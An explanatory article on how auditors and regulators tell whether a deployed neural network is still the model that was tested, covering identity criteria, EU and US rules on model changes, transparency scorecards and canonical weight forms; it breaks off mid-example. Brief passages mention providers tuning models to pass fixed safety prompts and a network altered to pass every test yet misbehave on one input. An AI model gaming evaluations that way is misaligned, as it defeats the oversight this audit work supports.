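# Comparing neural networks for audit and certification: standard forms, similarity measures and checks on deployed models

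## What it means for two neural networks to be the same model

A neural network is a mathematical function, fitted to data by a computer, that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or the next word of an answer. Companies, independent auditors and public authorities test networks for accuracy, bias or dangerous abilities, but each test covers only one version of one network. Developers keep changing their networks, often without changing the product name. Comparing networks for audit and certification means working out how the tested version relates to the version now in use, and whether the test result still applies.

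Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in January and reports that it reliably refuses to explain how to make nerve agents. In June a regulator asks whether the report still applies. Since January the company has kept the chatbot's name but has trained the network further on new conversations, compressed it to save money and rewritten the hidden instructions that precede every chat. The reference model is an exact copy of the January version, if anyone kept one. The served model is the network that answers users in June.

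*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits a claim like the auditor's into two assertions, that some configuration had the property and that people who use the name reach that configuration. The configuration tested in January did refuse, whatever the company does next, but the name may later refer to a different configuration. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name "GPT-4o" never changed, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

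A more exact name does not solve the problem. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated versions, and recorded the configuration code returned with each reply. Across 69,600 replies, the number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so a new code may reflect a different server rather than different weights. Even so, the results make it harder to assume that a dated name refers to one fixed system.

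### Networks, audits and certificates

A neural network is a sequence of layers, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. Layer 1 transforms the input, layer 2 transforms the result, and so on until layer L produces the output. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which are numbers learned in training, and then usually applies a simple fixed rule such as ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces for an input are the input's representation at that layer. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

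Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which changes the weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and shifts the outputs slightly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that "model" should mean the weights plus the architecture (the plan of the layers), and "system" should mean the model plus everything around it. By that definition, the company's new hidden instructions changed the system but not the model, although they could undo the January refusals just as well as retraining could.

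*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Certification turns such a finding into a formal statement that a product meets set requirements. Post-deployment monitoring gathers evidence once the product is in use, such as error rates, incidents and configuration changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it stays valid, and to lapse when those conditions fail. One obvious condition is that the model is still the same, but "the same" has at least five meanings.

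### Five senses of "the same"

In the simplest sense, two networks are the same model if their files are identical, with every stored number matching. Anyone who holds both files can check this by comparing their hashes, short strings computed from the files that in practice change if a single bit does. Identical files can still produce different outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain why the same weights, prompt and software give different text on different graphics chips. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. When two candidate tokens nearly tie, the rounding decides which is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Understanding and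 Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve hardware and software configurations. They also found that one model's template inserts the current date into the prompt, which by itself made up to 37.6% of prompts seem to diverge between chips on runs that crossed midnight.

Two networks compute the same function when f(x) = f′(x) for every possible input x. For example, swapping the two hidden neurons of a network that computes 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x), along with their weights, gives 5·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(2x). The output is the same for every x, but the file and its hash are different. A change to the weights that leaves the function the same is called a symmetry, and large networks have an enormous number of symmetries.

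A weaker criterion requires only that the two networks behave the same within a tolerance. Their outputs may differ by up to some amount ε on a stated set of inputs, or they may only need to agree on the top answer or reach about the same accuracy. A quantized copy often passes a test of this kind, though it fails both the identical-file and the identical-function test. The result can depend heavily on which tolerance is chosen. For example, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes two fine-tuned models that each score 60%, and so would pass a test of accuracy alone, but whose predictions overlap on only 20% of the items. If the overlap counts shared correct answers, 20% is the lowest possible for two scores of 60%, so the example is best read as a worst case.

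Two networks have similar internal activity when they form matching representations of the same inputs, perhaps after a rotation or a reordering of neurons. They can still give different outputs. For example, two loan-screening networks could be identical except that the last layer of one has the weights for "approve" and "refuse" swapped. Their internal activity would match perfectly up to that layer, but they would disagree on every applicant. Similar outputs can also come from different representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

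In the last sense, two networks are the same model if they come from the same production process, meaning the same code, data and training recipe. The random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, usually still varies. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained 45 small language models that differed from existing ones only in their seeds. The runs developed in highly consistent ways, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that such sibling models give to the next token. These probabilities diverge partway through training, then slowly converge again in larger models but never do in smaller ones. Siblings therefore count as the same model by process, even though they don't compute the same function.

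### What the regulator may be asking

The June question, "does the report still apply?", can mean four different things. The first is whether the served model is the audited model, which is settled by showing that the files are identical or that the models compute the same function, with some allowance for rounding. The second is whether the served model is derived from the audited one, as a fine-tuned copy is, even though it may behave very differently from its parent. The third is how far the served model has moved from the audited one. The answer is a distance, which means little without specifying what it measures and on which inputs. The fourth is whether the served model still meets the requirement.

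A similarity score can help answer the last question but can't settle it alone. Suppose a rule caps a classifier's error rate at 5%, the reference model erred on 3% of the auditor's cases, and the served model gives a different answer on 1% of those cases. Then the served model errs on at most 4% of them and passes. This conclusion depends on the cap, the reference model's margin below it and the cases tested, as well as the score. If the reference model had erred on 4.5%, the same 1% difference could have pushed the served model over the cap. Under a prohibition, such as the one on nerve agents, the differing 1% might consist entirely of forbidden answers.

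A system can also fail its requirement while its accuracy stays the same. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, describes a hospital triage system during an outbreak that changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains it nightly for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find the explanations useless in talks with families, and some stop trusting the system. Even without retraining, the outbreak would have made the original test data a poor guide to the patients now arriving. *Update Opacity* (2026) notes that many changes that require no new assessment under the EU's AI Act can still alter how users should rely on the outputs.

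### What each level of access allows

What an outsider can see determines which of these questions they can try to answer. Each row of the table includes the rows above it.

| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|
| Text only | Samples of replies; enough to show a difference, or to estimate how often answers differ |
| Log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities given to possible next tokens, which some interfaces return) | The output probabilities themselves, which reveal smaller shifts with fewer queries |
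| Activations (the numbers inside the layers) | Representations, layer by layer |
| Weights | The files, by hash; the weights themselves, as evidence of descent; in principle, the full functions |

Judging sameness of process takes something else again, namely training records.

Writers often classify access as black-, grey- or white-box, but they define these terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of the internals, including log probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having the logs and prompts of a deployed product but not the model's internals. Even white-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can be provided through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers,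 so an auditor who wants to hash the weight file needs to ask for the file itself. The typical black-box investigator in *AI Forensics* is an outside regulator who arrives after the fact, which is the position of the regulator in June in the top row of the table.

More access is not always worthwhile. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied access, data and computing power across three simulated audits. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a classifier's bias between two groups. For detecting lies in four large language models, access to one hidden layer brought most of the gain. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. None of the three audits compared model versions, but the last comes closest to catching a provider who serves one model and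 claims to serve another. It used small classifiers, so it is unclear how well its result carries over to large language models.

A comparison also requires comparable data from both models. If the auditor saved only text in January and nobody kept the reference model, there are no earlier log probabilities to compare with those obtained in June. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change considerably even during the weeks of testing before release, in which case the auditor's copy differs from the released model.

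### Is model identity only a convention?

In *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Glukhov (2026) argues that a trained network has no inherent identity for these methods to find. Two networks that agree on every input tested can still differ on the next one, so testing can show that they differ but can never establish that they are the same. Glukhov worries about a network that someone has modified to pass every test but misbehave on one particular input. Comparing weights doesn't settle the question either, because reordering neurons or rotating the internal coordinates yields endless sets of weights for the same function, and no mathematical fact makes one of them the real model. Calling two networks the same therefore means choosing an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts networks into groups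 and treats all members of a group as one.

Glukhov considers three rival views of what makes two networks the same model, and objects to each. The first is that only matching behaviour matters, but nobody can verify it beyond the tested inputs. The second is that the internals define the model, but they are not unique. The third is that authorities can govern the training process and ignore the resulting model, but somebody must still decide when two runs count as producing the same system. Glukhov therefore argues that rules that depend on identifying "the" AI system should state whether the basis is behavioural tolerances, structural conventions or guarantees about the process. For example, a quantized model may count as the same model as the original on one basis but not on another.

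Testing two networks from outside cannot establish that they are the same, but someone with both sets of weights can, in principle, prove it. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) turns the statement "some input makes these two networks differ" into a logical formula. If a solver shows that the formula has no solution, the networks agree on every input. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for ReLU networks, establishing equality within a tolerance is coNP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with network size. For a large language model, the obstacles to a proof are the prohibitive amount of computation and the need for access to both sets of weights.

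A model file computes only one function, apart from rounding differences, but many different files can compute that same function. A certifier who relies on a hash will therefore sometimes require a needless retest of a harmlessly reordered copy, but will not mistake different weights for the certified ones.

Certification by convention is also not new. Ferrario notes that EU medicines law exempts an applicant from certain trials if the product is "essentially similar" to an authorised one, and that medical-device law accepts clinical data from another device shown to be technically, biologically and clinically similar. Ferrario fairly objects that this wording is too loose for AI, but the objection doesn't count against certifying by a criterion. Glukhov's argument is therefore best read as a demand for explicit criteria, which is hard to reject.

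Glukhov asks for an equivalence relation and offers behavioural tolerance as a possible basis. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Matching within a tolerance does not meet this requirement. After ten updates, each within ε of the one before, a model can end up 10ε from where it began, even though no one would say that any single update produced a new model. A rule based on tolerance therefore has to name a fixed reference model and compare every later version with it.

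Writing down the criterion does not ensure that it is the one applied. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows how a record system can declare one rule of sameness and apply another without contradicting itself. For instance, a version number may go up at every edit to a text whose declared identity depends only on its content. Similarly, a model registry could declare that all versions within a tolerance are one certified model while its software issues a new identifier at every upload. Every entry would be accurate, but the registry would be applying a rule that nobody had written down.

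## Where the rules depend on whether a model has changed

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

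### The EU's test for high-risk systems

Article 3(23) of the Act sets two conditions for a substantial modification. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. A planned change that stays within the limits set at the start is therefore not substantial.

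A change can affect a system's compliance without breaking it. If retraining raises a hiring tool's error rate for older applicants from 3% to 4%, for example, the tool may still meet every requirement, but to a different degree. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), counts such changes among those that can be substantial. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Under Article 3(23), a provider could run the old and new versions side by side and argue from matching outputs that the change did not affect compliance. That argument might fail under the recital's wording, because a possible effect would be enough. A recital guides interpretation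 but cannot override an article, so the comparison is probably still worth making.

Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the modified system never leaves the organisation already using it, but the provider does not always have to redo every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification did not affect. Technical comparison could have a direct legal use here, as evidence of which aspects were unaffected.

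Under the same article, changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This gives providers what CERRE calls a strategic choice. They can have one narrow version assessed and need reassessment often, or they can prove more at the start by having a broad range of future versions assessed, then update freely within that range. If they choose the broad range, an outsider checking the served model needs to know the permitted range as well as the reference model.

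Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over responsibility for it. So does a company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, for example by using a general chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, even if the chatbot itself stays the same. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds that the new provider has no direct duty to tell the original one about the modification.

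Providers must also register high-risk systems in an EU database. Annex VIII lists the required information, including the trade name and any other unambiguous reference that allows others to identify and trace the system. A hash of the weights would fit that description, but a provider could argue that a version number does too. Ristea and Mavroudis saw many configuration codes behind single dated names, which suggests that a version number may not identify a system precisely.

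The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

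Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them, though it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on overlaps with product law. In May 2026 the Commission released *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deal only with whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and they do not seem to have appeared since, so providers have a definition of substantial modification but no official examples.

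### A hiring tool and a hospital

CERRE's examples show how much the missing guidelines would have to settle. A retailer buys a job-application screening system that the vendor has had assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the initial assessment. It then describes four milder changes, for which the answer is less clear.

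| Change to the hiring tool | Do the network's weights change? | Why the legal answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all job roles | No | The purpose grows, but within the same listed use |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Yes | Accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring formula and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | No | The risks may shift although code and training data stay the same |
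| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Yes | It depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a swap |

A comparison of weights would flag the retraining and the replacement but not the change of settings, which could matter just as much. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women score above 70, while 80% of men and 75% of women score above 60. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 raises women's selection rate from about two-thirds of men's to more than nine-tenths. Raising it back to 70 would undo the improvement. The network would be identical throughout, but the system's compliance with a requirement on bias could change twice.

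In CERRE's other main case, a hospital runs four AI systems from different vendors. Before an operation, system A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and after the operation system C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D helps to allocate beds, based partly on C's output. A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor declared this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

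The other vendors validated B and C on A's old scores. Suppose C applies its tighter alarm threshold to any patient A scores above 10% risk, and the recalibration moves one patient from 12% to 8%. The new score may well be the better estimate, but the patient now gets the looser threshold, and nobody has tested whether C still catches deterioration in patients like this one. C's file and its output for any given input have not changed.

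The Act's definition applies to one system at a time, and comparing a network with its earlier version also covers only one system. To find the problem in the hospital, somebody would have to run the whole pathway on the same patients with the old A and then with the new A, and compare the resulting doses and alarms. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible for this, since the risk arises between products from four different companies.

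Testing can also make it unclear whether a system counts as changed. Providers often send a random share of users to a new version to compare it with the old one. CERRE notes that if a high-risk system is already in use, an authority could regard such a trial either as research and development or as deployment of a modified system, which might need a new assessment. An outsider who queried the service during the trial could get answers from either model under the same name.

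CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial modification rules as far as possible, so that fear of reassessment doesn't deter providers from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. Because many small changes can add up, the paper suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification. Such a check would need to compare the current model with the original reference model, not just with the previous version.

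### Computation or behaviour as the test for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not go through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a later one with. The Act has separate rules for their providers, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when this happens, which it describes in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, as the digital-policy project CADE explains in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

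In principle, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). As a practical indicator, the guidelines count the modifier as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

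If a model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations uses one two-thousandth of that amount, so it stays below the threshold even if its fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to help with weapons. A company that spends 3 × 10²⁴ operations on teaching the model better Finnish becomes a provider, whether or not any dangerous ability has changed. Changes can also accumulate without any company crossing the threshold. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original computation, together they will have used more than the original training did.

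*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes tests based mainly on behaviour. It defines silent updates as changes that materially affect users without public disclosure, and it suggests three kinds of trigger. A large enough change in scores on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in the answers to a large set of prompts would require the provider to update its documentation. Changing a component around the model, such as the system prompt (the hidden instructions), a safety filter or the routing of requests, would require a log entry within a fixed time. The compute indicator doesn't register these component changes, since they involve no training.

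Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing the thresholds is the hard part. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has also worked on behavioural measures. If the prompts are fixed, providers have an incentive to keep the model's answers to them stable while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall expect that rotating the prompts or keeping some of them secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. A threshold based on training computation is easier to administer, because a company can work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold, without choosing any prompts. Such a threshold is a workable rule for deciding who is responsible for a model, but a poor guide to whether earlier safety results still hold.

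### Change plans and frontier laws in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than the EU in setting out how companies can get changes approved in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. Under FDA guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer should submit three documents: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, and significant ones may need a new submission.

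Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a sepsis alarm every year, and each new version must catch at least 90% of the cases in a set test to qualify for release under the plan. The regulator sees the test and the threshold before anyone knows the result. The EU's definition of substantial modification still lacks such a test and threshold. However, the plan covers only the device itself. The update to system A in CERRE's hospital also followed a plan declared in advance, but it could still disturb the systems that relied on A.

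State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, leave more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report, as the law doesn't set a threshold. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to its own criterion, but a company with a lax criterion would have to publish few reports.

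New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A year is a long time to rely on one audit by the standards of Brundage and colleagues.

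### What an outsider can check today

All these rules assume that somebody can tell which version of a model is in use. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far public information makes this possible. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an interface, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and the retirement of old models. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

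| What the company makes public | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version or date in the model's name | 9 of 9 |
| Changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Which version a general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changes relevant to safety, marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Exact version used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
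| Verifiable link from the interface to the evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Which dated version runs the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of the companies thus publish serious safety results but don't tie them to the product they sell. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't explain in the report which of them produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models, with ten documented releases in nineteen months. If a model that changed at that pace were subject to an Illinois-style annual audit, there would be about six releases between audits.

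Abraham and Bucknall use "chain of custody" to mean a link from the evaluated model to the served one that outsiders can check. Anthropic came closest to a complete one. It uses fixed identifiers, and its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results across several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they do not all describe the released model.

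The zero for verifiable links depends on a strict reading of the criterion. The paper's definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to match a reply from the interface with the evaluation of that version. Anthropic's fixed identifiers seem to allow something close to this. Abraham and Bucknall still give no credit, because the identifier in the reply is the company's own statement, and nothing public confirms that the weights, system prompt and filters match the evaluated ones. That is the right standard for a regulator who suspects deception, but matching names would help a good deal if the regulator only wants to know which report an honest company means. Eight of the nine companies do not offer even matching names.

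Users can also reach many models through hosts, companies that run other developers' models on their own servers. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on four criteria, and six hosts met three of them. The same model can still differ from one host to the next. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not. Withdrawal dates also differ. Amazon's Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own interface.

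Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones. This seems too strong, because the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash. The hash does show that a firm link between evaluation and deployment is practical.

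Outsiders could run their own tests instead of relying on documents, but the companies' terms of service may prevent this. Six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses, aimed at competing products, that could cover it. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, prohibits benchmarking outright. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith.

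The scores have limits. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. In one place the paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in the behaviour of individual versions. Meta's interface was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which may have lowered the company's score. The scorecard measures only what the companies make public, so a company with good internal records may still score low, and a high score doesn't show that a company follows its own documentation.

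*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate study from the 2026 ICML conference, reached the same main result after reviewing the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None met its full criterion, which requires a named version of the evaluated model, a version identifier visible in the interface, and an account of which changes lead to re-evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims. Because both studies relied on public documents about the same industry, their agreement adds less confidence than two independent measurements would.

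The ICML study also tested deployed models in four small probes. One looked at replies that steer a user away from a dangerous request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. A second found differences between DeepSeek V3 endpoints, the separate addresses through which companies serve the model. A third found that a single deployment behaved differently in different languages. The fourth sent requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness and found that behaviour still varied over time.

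These probes provide only limited evidence of silent updates. An unchanged network can behave differently in English and Thai, so the language result bears on whether an evaluation in one language applies to another, not on whether the model has changed. Variation over 30 days could come from new weights, a new filter or the rounding differences between chips that Cooper and colleagues describe. The study acknowledges that it cannot cleanly attribute the variations to any particular cause.

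Regulators can get more information than the public can. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could ask a provider for the hash of the evaluated weights and a log of every later change. But it would be relying on the provider's own account unless it could test that account against the model that users reach.

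## Putting a network's weights into a standard form

The AI Office might request a hash of the evaluated weights, but that hash would not match a harmlessly reordered copy of the network. A standard form, or canonical form, could solve this. A fixed procedure turns every rearranged copy of a network into the same set of weights, and the certifier hashes that set instead of the original file. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) expects canonical forms and similarity measures to greatly simplify network certification and monitoring. Whether they do depends on which rearrangements a procedure can undo and how often providers make them.

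### Reordering and rescaling in ReLU networks

In a hidden layer, neuron j computes aⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where x is the list of numbers from the layer below, wⱼ holds the neuron's incoming weights, and bⱼ is its bias, a constant added before ReLU is applied. Each neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ, where vⱼ is the outgoing weight of neuron j. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's output as long as each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

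Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c makes its result c times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect:

v·ReLU(w·x + b) = (v/c)·ReLU(cw·x + cb)

A negative scaling factor c doesn't work, because the neuron would then respond to the inputs that used to give zero. But c can be any positive number and can differ between neurons, so rescaling alone gives infinitely many sets of weights for one function. Kutomanov cites a proof that a linear change to a layer's values gives the same result before or after ReLU only if it combines reordering with positive rescaling.

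Other kinds of layer have other symmetries, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes component by component. For example, if a network uses the S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but rescaling them does not. The symmetries are far larger when two layers have no activation function between them, because the first layer's weights W₁ and the second layer's weights W₂ then act only through their product, and W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) for any invertible matrix G. A procedure for finding the standard form therefore has to suit the architecture.

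### The symmetries of transformers

Most language models are transformers, which keep one vector of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Each attention layer has several "heads" that move information between tokens in parallel. A head multiplies one token's vector x by a query matrix Q and another token's vector y by a key matrix K. The match between the two results determines how much information the first token receives from the second. A value matrix selects what to copy from the second token, and an output matrix writes it into the first token's vector.

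The layer adds up the results of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Within a head, the score for two tokens x and y is xQKᵀyᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The score depends on Q and K only through the product QKᵀ, so inserting any invertible matrix U and its inverse between them changes nothing, since QUU⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, report an earlier theorem that a single attention layer has no other symmetries, provided that its matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions almost surely.

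But many current models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then becomes xQRKᵀyᵀ, where R is a rotation. Inserting U now leaves the score unchanged only if URU⁻¹ = R for every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that U can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in U from 16,384 to 128. The freedom to insert a matrix between values and outputs remains, because there is no rotation between them.

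Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, adds another restriction. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that all the query heads in a group must share one invertible change. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) checks simple rescalings in a block like those in Meta's Llama models, which combines grouped queries with rotary encoding, and finds that the rescalings stay exact if each group uses a single factor.

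Another symmetry spans the whole network. If the space containing the token vectors is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match, the rotations cancel. This depends on how the network rescales the vectors between layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation does change. Tran and colleagues note that the symmetry therefore holds strictly only for RMSNorm, and that LayerNorm networks need rewriting first. RMSNorm also usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which has to be moved into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

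### From weights to a hash

For a ReLU network, Kutomanov gives a way to remove the freedom to rescale. Adding a sort and a hash completes the procedure:

1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, compute the length of its incoming weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Divide the incoming weights and the bias by this length.
2. Multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same length, so that the function stays the same.
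3. Sort the neurons by a fixed key. A simple one is dictionary order, which compares the first incoming weights, then the second ones if the first are equal, and so on. Each neuron's outgoing weights move with it.
4. Repeat for the next hidden layer. The output layer stays unnormalised, because no later layer could compensate.
5. Write the numbers in a fixed format and hash them.

The first layer has to be complete before the second begins, since steps 2 and 3 change the second layer's incoming weights.

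For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and zero biases. The first neuron has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, and the second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1. Someone copies the network, reversing the order of the neurons and rescaling both. The copy's first neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight −0.5, and its second has incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.2.

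| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Length | Normalised incoming weights | New outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 4) | 2 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 |
| Original: (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
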